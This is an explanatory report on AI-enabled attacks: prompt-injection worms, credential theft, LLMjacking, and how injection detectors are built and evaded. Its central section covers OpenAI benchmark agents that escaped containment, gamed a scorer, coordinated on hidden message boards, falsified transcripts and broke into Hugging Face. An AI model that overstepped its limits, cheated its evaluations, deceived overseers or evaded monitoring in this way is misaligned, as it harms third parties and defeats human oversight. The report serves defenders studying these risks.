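In August 2025, attackers put malware in Nx, a popular build tool, that looked for AI coding assistants on the victim's machine and prompted them to search for files worth stealing. That malware did not spread by itself. In February 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*, a report by the security company Socket, described a worm that did. It was in at least 19 npm packages, spread with stolen npm and GitHub credentials, and collected keys for nine language model providers. It also added a malicious tool to the settings of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The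 tool's description contained a prompt injection meant to make the assistant gather more credentials.

This worm used prompts to help it steal, but it spread from machine to machine through ordinary code. As of early December 2026, no worm has been publicly reported to spread outside a laboratory through prompts alone.

R may be below 1 for most real agents. Current models refuse most injections, and many agents can't send messages to strangers without approval. However, outbreaks could also go unnoticed, because a prompt worm could travel through private mailboxes and chat channels that outsiders can't search, and an outbreak that died out after a few agents might look like isolated injections. Research on this kind of spread is also at an early stage. Xu and colleagues consider defences for single models well established, but describe work on the risks between interacting agents as still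 largely exploratory. No one has published a measurement of R for agents in ordinary use.

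## What happens when stolen credentials are used at machine speed?

Attackers can use one stolen credential to find the next, because a system they enter with one often contains others. The Shai-Hulud worm did this, but attackers can also do it without a worm. Scripts now test stolen cloud keys within seconds. In an intrusion that became public in September 2026, AI agents helped an attacker get from one exposed web service to a company's cloud keys in under ten hours.

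### Why thieves want agents' credentials

An agent that answers customers' questions may need separate tokens for the customer database, the company's email and a calendar, and it has to keep them where it can use them without asking a person. It is easiest to store long-lived tokens in a plain text file, but thieves know where to look for these files. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that requested files by name from decoy servers in August and September. The files included the settings of several AI coding assistants and files where cloud keys are usually stored.

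Coding assistants may also lead to more leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code changes during 2025, or roughly 78,000 a day. That was 34% more than the year before, and AI-assisted changes leaked secrets about twice as often. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The higher rate also doesn't prove that the assistants cause the leaks, because people may use them more on projects that need a lot of keys.

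Many leaked keys stay valid. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 88% of the credentials tested for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, still worked. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of an account, and 526 of them were root keys, which carry all the powers of the account's owner.

Machine identities are also harder to monitor than people's accounts. A 3 a.m. login from another continent looks odd for an accountant, who may also notice the alert, but an agent might work all night and call different services for every task. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Human Oversight* (2026) argues that access systems were never built to tell a person from an agent acting for that person. A service that receives a valid token usually has little other evidence of who sent it, so the thief looks like the agent. The thief also avoids the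 password prompt and any second check, because the owner already completed them to get the token.

### How one credential leads to the next

The cycle has four steps: find credentials, test them, use the ones that work, and search whatever they give access to for more credentials. Fixed scripts can do much of this.

Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* details the credentials stolen in one automated attack. The attacker broke into websites through a known flaw, and scripts then collected the credentials without further manual work. The attack compromised 766 machines within 24 hours. Cisco Talos could count what was stolen because the attacker had left one copy of the control panel without a password. About 92% of the machines held database credentials, 78% held private keys for logging in to other machines, and 26% held AWS credentials. The stolen data also included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other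 AI services.

Stolen credentials may have expired, so attackers test them. hrbrmstr ran decoys that handed out fake AWS credentials, which raise an alert when anyone uses them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. Five days later, a machine in Brussels was just as quick. Both requested the cheapest model in its family, probably to see whether the credentials worked.

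CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a similar experiment in May. In six cases, thieves first used the stolen keys roughly 30 to 105 seconds after the theft, and in a seventh they took 37 minutes. Some of the machines that tested the keys had never contacted the decoy, so another machine must have passed the keys on. One program spent six minutes checking whether its key gave access to storage, email and notification services. Both experiments were small and covered only AWS, but in both, some thieves used the keys less than two minutes after stealing them.

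Software can use a working stolen credential very quickly. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* records 56 cloud requests in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds, during what it calls an AI-run intrusion. A language model can't read a result and choose the next request in that time, so the requests were presumably prepared as a batch. The whole intrusion involved eight identities in four accounts and lasted 16 days, so the speed of a burst is a poor guide to how long an attack takes.

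The loop sustains itself when each working credential leads, on average, to more than one new working credential, just as a worm spreads when its R is above 1. An attacker with a particular target needs only one useful credential at each step. If a search finds ten tokens, and each independently has a 20% chance of opening another useful system, the chance that at least one does is about 89%.

The figures from Cisco Talos don't show how fast the loop grows in practice, because nobody reported how many of the stolen login keys gave access to another machine.

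A script that looks for known kinds of key in known places can get stuck on an unfamiliar file or error message, but an AI agent can read it and work out what to try next. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a case from a Google report of 8 September 2026. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions to build a group of agents. The attacker planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the campaign took thousands of credentials, and the agents fixed errors and switched network addresses without an operator.

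### The ten-hour intrusion

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* follows the loop through a ransomware attack on one unnamed company. A human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while AI agents did most of the work in between.

1. The attacker got into the network through a public programming interface, and an agent mapped the services inside.
2. Other agents searched the company's code repositories and pulled out tokens and passwords that developers had written into the code.
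3. Some of those tokens opened the secrets manager, a vault where the company kept its credentials. The attacker took administrator credentials from it.
4. The attacker ran custom jobs in the company's build pipeline to extract cloud access keys.
5. With the cloud keys, the attacker sent requests to the company's own AI endpoints, the addresses where its programs reach language models. The attacker could then run further operations on the victim's computing power and at its expense.

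The attack used more than 50 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and did not need a new software flaw. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) quotes the analyst Sakshi Grover, who thinks each platform may have had its own controls. The weakness lay in the connections between the platforms, because a token in the code gave access to the vault.

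One control that held was branch protection, which blocked the attacker's attempt to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud setup. It is a repository rule that can, for example, reject any change to the main branch that another person hasn't approved. A similar rule had limited the damage at Datadog. Such rules work even against an attacker with a valid token, as long as the token has only ordinary permissions.

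But the rule protected only those files. The agents set up several other ways back in, including login keys, cloud identities and pipeline jobs, so revoking one credential would not have removed the attacker.

The comparison with human speed is much less certain than the attack's ten-hour duration. Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Two weeks could mean 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the attack, or ten eight-hour working days, which is only eight times as long. Unit 42 also likens the attack to a coordinated effort by several teams, so part of the time saved must come from agents working in parallel, but it gives no times for the individual steps. Unit 42 sells a service for defending against AI-driven attacks.

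During ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used frontier models and agent software built for attacks, but had good reason to sound formidable. Investigators found traces consistent with this claim, such as parallel calls to several models, structured notes that passed information between agents, and scripts that looked AI-written. The evidence that agents took part is fairly strong, but it is less clear how much they decided alone. Sanchit Vir Gogia, another analyst whom eSecurity Planet quotes, calls the attack a "human-directed intrusion".

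### The Drift token theft

Attackers who stole tokens from Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, reached far more organisations, apparently without using an AI agent of their own. Companies connect Drift to other services by granting it OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without a password. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

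*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, from at least 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe collecting credentials was the main purpose. Customer records are a reasonable place to look for them because people sometimes paste passwords into support requests.

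*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The tokens for all of them belonged to one product, Drift, so the attacker did not have to fool Drift's language model or break into each company separately. The programs in the logs were ordinary Python scripts and a tool whose name suggests it fetched data from many organisations. A script was enough because the same few queries worked on every customer's records.

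On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. This closed the route into Salesforce but did not protect passwords in the data the attacker had already copied. Investigators later found that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

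### The Sysdig case

On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that it attributes partly to an AI agent. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives a timeline in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Attacker enters a server through a known flaw in marimo, a programming tool |
| 18:24:14 | Attacker starts collecting credentials |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen AWS key |
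| 19:26:52 | Attacker requests a login key from the AWS secrets store |
| 19:30:30 | Attacker uses that key to log in to a second server |
| 19:32:23 | Attacker sends the last recorded query to an internal database |

The report says the attack took under an hour, but its timeline adds up to about 69 minutes. The stolen cloud keys went unused for 48 of those minutes, counting from the end of the first session. Once the attacker started using the keys, reaching and copying the database took less than six minutes, including 113 seconds on the second server. Clark suggests the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another during the gap. A person may have had to do that by hand, though nothing in the logs confirms it.

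Clark infers from the style of the commands on the second server that an agent issued them. One included a note in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The commands cut their output short and separated the parts with markers, which helps a program read the results. Later commands used a password and file locations that earlier ones had just found. They also came from six network addresses within two minutes, which would be awkward for a person typing.

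Clark also thinks the attacker guessed the name of a database table, as a language model might. This argument is weaker, because the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. An agent is still the most likely explanation for the last two minutes, since a fixed script would rarely leave such notes or adapt so readily. Clark doesn't say whether the servers were real or decoys. If they were decoys, the credentials may have been unusually easy to find.

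### The trade in stolen AI access

A thief who steals an AI key can profit from it without breaking into anything else. LLMjacking means taking over someone's paid access to language models to use or resell it. Business Standard (2026), citing a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a related technique called cost harvesting, in which the attacker runs up the victim's bill on purpose.

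The bills can grow quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Google's incident responders handled. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026), and some reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access (David, *LLMjacking*, 2026). These are the worst cases from companies that called for help, so the typical loss is probably much smaller. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill.

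Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, also examined a collection of stolen data released on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of working session tokens for AI providers and other technology companies, as well as dozens of working keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the login page. Sellers advertise such tokens together with "checkers", programs that test whether a token is still valid.

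Different people can handle different parts of this trade. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which separate but connected groups found, tested and sold access to poorly protected AI systems. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. That count shows how much searching took place, but it doesn't measure losses because decoys have no customers.

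Resellers sometimes sell access for 70% to 90% less than the official price. One service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Other resellers don't need stolen keys. Kirk found one with nearly 900 active users that collected the free $100 credits Amazon gives new customers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the cheap access is stolen.

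### What a short-lived token prevents

The usual advice is to replace permanent keys with tokens that expire soon. If a thief steals a one-hour token just after a service issues it and uses it ten seconds later, the same delay as in the decoy experiment, the thief still has 59 minutes and 50 seconds of access.

Thieves don't always arrive just after a token's issue. Suppose the theft comes at a random moment in the token's life. If the token lasts for a time L and the thief waits for a time t before using it, the chance that it still works is

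(L − t) / L

or zero if t is longer than L. The table uses a delay of one minute, the 48 minutes from the Sysdig case, and 17 hours. In the CyberDesserts experiment, someone was still trying one of the stolen keys at least 17 hours after the decoy had closed.

| Token lifetime | Used after 1 minute | Used after 48 minutes | Used after 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 20% | 0% |
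| 1 day | 99.9% | 97% | 29% |
| 90 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A one-hour token lifetime barely affects a thief who acts within a minute, but it makes stockpiling nearly pointless. A reseller would need a steady supply of new tokens to offer a monthly plan. Expiry also limits the bill. At $100,000 a day, 59 minutes of fraudulent use costs about $4,100, while a permanent key could cost $1 million in ten days.

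The limit works only if the thief can't renew access. The Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. An intruder who is still on the agent's machine can copy the next token when it arrives.

An attacker can also use a short-lived token to obtain a permanent credential. In the Sysdig case, less than six minutes passed between the first use of the cloud key and the last database query, so a fresh one-hour token would have lasted about ten times as long as the attacker needed. The login key and database password that the attacker obtained would have kept working after that token expired.

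## What did the Hugging Face intrusion show about attacks run by agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being told to. A person seems to have chosen hackerbot-claw's targets and set the goals of the ten-hour intrusion, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face picked the target and worked out the steps themselves. They used leaked tokens, a malicious dataset and stolen credentials. They averaged fewer than three recorded actions a minute, but several hundred of them worked in parallel, and they lost very little when an attempt failed.

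### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw.

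Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board where they planned the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more they turned to forbidden methods.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that many of the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would also read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. These agents already knew how to compute the answer to their task. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Hugging Face had inferred from the logs that the agents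 wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions.

The scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have cheated and got full marks by submitting the computed answers, without attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face could hardly have predicted the attack by asking what a criminal would want from the company.

### The way in

On 8 and 9 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The table shows what followed. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the approximate times, and the exact times come from Hugging Face's timeline.

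| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | An agent asks the others for Hugging Face credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working user tokens in public |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server return its own files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters |
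| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |

OpenAI counts 14 exposed user credentials, all in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent that found them confirmed that the accounts could upload files, then shared the credentials with the other agents.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. One agent uploaded a dataset that made a server return its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. A later dataset made the server run the agents' commands. The build pipelines that hackerbot-claw attacked had a similar weakness. The malicious datasets were poisoning only in a loose sense, because the program that trusted them was ordinary software and the agents did not need to fool a language model at Hugging Face.

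From there the agents repeated the familiar cycle of finding credentials and using them to reach more. The biggest step came from a configuration mistake. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), one stolen credential belonged to a shared account that somebody had wrongly placed in an administrators' group, so it gave administrator access to several clusters, groups of machines that run a company's services. The agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue valid tokens themselves. Short token lifetimes don't help against an attacker who can do this, at least until the company replaces the key.

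SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that once the agents could run code, most of what they achieved depended on exposed service credentials. The agents found new software flaws, but ordinary mistakes in handling credentials gave them much of their access.

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. They also opened a draft change to a private repository, but it never became part of the code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or software packages it distributes.

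### How the agents shared results

OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used the server this way, sending over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Once one agent posted a discovery on the board, all the others could use it. For example, one agent recovered a production credential and posted it, and another in a separate test used it to obtain keys for Hugging Face's cloud storage. The malicious dataset first worked at about 04:40 on 11 July, and by 06:00 the share of agents taking part in the attack was rising fast. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

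Messages from other agents affected agents much as indirect prompt injection does. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat. One researcher suggested that the agents might have carried over a habit of collaborating from training, where OpenAI sometimes rewards it.

The 90% figure is unsuitable as the acceptance rate in the formula for R because the agents that were asked for help mostly ran on the same model and had the same goal as the agents asking. An assistant that sorts a company's mail would have no such reason to join.

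The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

Discoveries that agents shared could also remain usable after those agents were stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different model found forging code and a signing key that the stopped agents had left on OpenAI's package server. They used these to regain administrator access to the server.

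The agents were less successful when they needed somebody else to load what they had planted. They replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's cache with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had loaded it. Like other poisoning attacks, this one depended on an event the agents couldn't bring about by working faster.

### How fast was the attack?

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 2.7 a minute over just under 108 hours. The daily counts below are from noze, and the rates are calculated from them.

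| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Using stolen credentials |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data, cleaning up |

Even on the busiest day, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. A person could keep that up for a few minutes, and the burst of requests in the Elastic case was thousands of times faster. The Hugging Face figures are lower limits because the company reconstructed the attack from logs recovered from one outside machine that the agents used as a base. The first two days came before the break-in, and from the start of 11 July the agents averaged about 3.4 actions a minute.

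If about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions, each averaged about 25. The true average is probably higher because the count omits many actions, but most agents didn't have to work quickly for the group to make rapid progress. Hugging Face saw this as the work of one busy intruder, and its reports mostly refer to "the agent" in the singular.

The agents also kept going for longer than a person could, and the busiest day of the attack was a Saturday. A person completing one action a minute would need about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour working days, to carry out 17,600 actions.

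Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the actions failed. A dead end can take up a human attacker's whole day, while a group of agents can follow many other leads in the meantime. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The company attributes this to agents testing more paths and replacing failed ones faster, while defenders have more evidence to interpret.

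The group could keep working after losing agents, and it risked them in ways a human crew would hesitate to risk its members. While looking for ways to cheat the scorer, agents recruited others with little computing budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent tried to force its test environment to restart and never reported back. The others concluded that the method was fatal and warned against repeating it.

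The agents took much longer to find a way in than to spread. After the first working tokens turned up, they needed 19 hours to make the malicious dataset work and another 11 to run a command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI reports that they then took under 13 hours to get administrative and host-level access across several clusters. Judging by Hugging Face's timeline, they got the first administrator credential about seven hours into that period.

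This is similar to the human-directed attack that Unit 42 described, which took under ten hours. The two attacks began and ended at different points, so we can't tell from them whether a human in charge speeds up an attack or slows it down. Both suggest that a company may have less than a day between an attacker's first foothold and the loss of its most powerful credentials.

### What Hugging Face noticed

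Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted triage with finding the intrusion. The company's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and the connection between several alerts revealed the break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the attack logs in hours instead of days, though it had to run an open model itself because hosted models refused the work.

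Automated detection caught the intrusion, but late. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", presumably on Monday 13 July. By then, the agents had had administrator access since Saturday night. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or put them together in time. Knostic, a security company that published lessons from Hugging Face's security team, also lists alerts with the wrong level of urgency.

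Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

Hugging Face's response was also only part of the reason the attack ended. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down, because so many stopped at once and the researchers saw no agents discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, when activity had already fallen sharply, so nobody knows how much further the full group would have got.

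### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion began.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The incident report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents scanning the internal network during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
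| 5 July | An outage led to the discovery that agents had administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known flaws, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal identities | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

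The alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A firmer response to them might have prevented the intrusion. On 5 July, OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used but didn't address their tendency to look for such routes and share them. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was. The first of the agents that later joined the attack started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and within 20 hours some agents were exchanging messages on the new server.

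OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face 23 days after the first of the two alerts and a week after the last recovered action.

After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI first contacted it as a worried customer, asking on 17 July whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while responding to the intrusion. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI had not connected its misbehaving agents to any victim.

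### How much carries over to criminal attacks

The agents had capabilities that a criminal might not be able to obtain. Most ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without some of its usual safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tools and instructions from its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. These results need independent confirmation, because OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after an embarrassing incident. Even without that confirmation, the intrusion doesn't show how often OpenAI's released products would do the same.

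Kaspersky, which sells security software, notes in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* that security researchers have argued for months that attackers can already use open models this way. The Hugging Face case does not test that argument, because none of the agents ran on an open model. The scale may also be hard to copy, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. A criminal would have to pay for that computing or steal it, for example through LLMjacking.

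The agents' aims were also unusual, since they mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer rather than Hugging Face's security staff. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever an agent issued a destructive cloud command, it asked the system only to simulate the result. A criminal's agents might be harder to detect, or might destroy data before anyone could respond. The detection record from this intrusion could therefore overstate or understate how well defenders would detect other attackers. OpenAI predicts that criminals will soon use groups of agents.

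The main facts are well supported because the two companies' records match, down to the stolen credentials. The agents' motives are less certain. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their review and could redact non-public information. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read the transcripts. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which suggests how much evidence a few days of agent activity can leave.

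The transcripts are not fully reliable, because agents had developed a way to record one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

### Notices to other organisations

In July, Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four public services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI then began a wider review of its models' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported on 2 October.

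OpenAI sends a notice even when it can't tell whether the information an agent read was meant to be public, so a notice does not always mean a break-in. The confirmed activity includes bypassing access restrictions, using exposed credentials and turning public web pages into message boards.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies received notices. In one case, an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September.

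Agents also used a German programming wiki as a message board. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). The activity later stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who found the activity think OpenAI staff probably noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode at the time.

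These cases suggest that the Hugging Face intrusion was not an isolated event, because agents had used exposed credentials and improvised message boards elsewhere. They don't show how often agents behave this way, because that would require comparing the number of notices with the total number of agent runs. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records and expects to notify more organisations. So far, it has found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

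## Can defenders tell an automated attack from ordinary activity?

Defenders can catch many automated attacks, but they also flag a lot of harmless activity, and detectors that recognise known attacks often fail when attackers adapt to them. Defenders can examine content (whether a text contains an injection or malicious code), behaviour (whether an account or agent is doing what it should) and pace (how fast actions come, and in what pattern). Automated attackers leave more evidence because they repeat themselves, but they can also vary each attempt, and legitimate agents now work fast and around the clock too.

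### Recognising an injection

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested how well language models and a purpose-built detector recognise injections in web pages. They built 38,675 pairs of pages, mainly from pages that a browser agent had read in ordinary use over about a year. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed just by learning which kinds of site attract attacks. Most of the injections came from live websites.

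The table gives results for pages in HTML. The share of injections caught is calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a very small model trained on other pages from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. It checks 1,000 pages for about $0.18, while the frontier models cost between $19 and $181. When given pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones.

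Chen and colleagues' data collection also shows how often a deployed detector can be wrong. The browser agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added several hundred thousand more that contained suspicious phrases. They then had three language models vote twice on each page and kept it only if at least four of the six votes were for a working injection. 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, roughly nine in ten of its flags were wrong by this standard.

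A model may also follow an injection that it can recognise. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified that injection when asked only to look for one. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model runs it, though it also produces the false alarms shown in the table.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Developers choose a detector's settings using known attacks, but an attacker can use other kinds. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three published detectors to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them on other kinds of attack without changing the settings. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks at most about a 1% probability of being attacks. A company that sent only borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore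 have let nearly all of the missed attacks through.

Attackers can evade a detector more easily when they know its rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of 20 from an attacker who had read its published list of word substitutions. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave an attacking program a description of each defence and up to ten tries at each web page. The attack was a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again, and a button that led to the attacker's page or started a download. The researchers tested two agents, one that saw screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and one that saw only screenshots. With no defence, the attack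 succeeded 89% of the time against the first agent and 92% against the second.

A detector called SnapGuard cut these rates to 15.9% and 24.3%, but they rose to 80.6% and 78.3% after the attacker adapted. SnapGuard's early success came mostly from reacting to how visually simple the test pages were, which the attacker could change, and had little to do with recognising the attack.

Another detector, WARD, did little to stop the original attack. After Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their attack pages, it stopped every attack of that kind, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the first agent and 38.9% for the second. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Both agents ran on a small open model, so the success rates are weak evidence about frontier agents, but the detectors' false alarms don't depend on which model the agent uses.

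Defenders can collect an automated attacker's failed attempts and use them as new training examples. But the easiest examples to collect may be the weakest attacks. Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their benchmark unchanged against seven agents, and the injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. After a program revised them over up to 64 attempts, they worked on between 31% and 95% of tasks. Wang and colleagues found that developers still test defences mainly against hand-written templates.

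### How BewAIre works

Datadog's detector, BewAIre, scans pull requests for malicious code. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its internal and public repositories, according to Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. BewAIre flagged hackerbot-claw's first pull request within seconds.

1. BewAIre extracts the lines that a pull request changes and adds information about the author and the repository. It splits very large changes into pieces, and a single malicious piece makes the whole change malicious.
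2. An inexpensive language model labels the change as suspicious or benign. If the label is benign, the process ends there.
3. A stronger model investigates suspicious changes as an agent with tools. It can open other files, check the author's history, and look for malicious code that someone added and then quietly removed. It can also check whether the change brings in a package with a misleading name.
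4. A malicious verdict becomes an alert in Datadog's security monitoring system, with a written explanation. The incident response team reviews it and declares an incident if necessary.

In the hackerbot-claw case, BewAIre's first model detected the command hidden in a file name, and its second detected that the account was seven days old and had no followers or profile information. Because BewAIre uses both content and behaviour, it is harder to evade by rewording alone.

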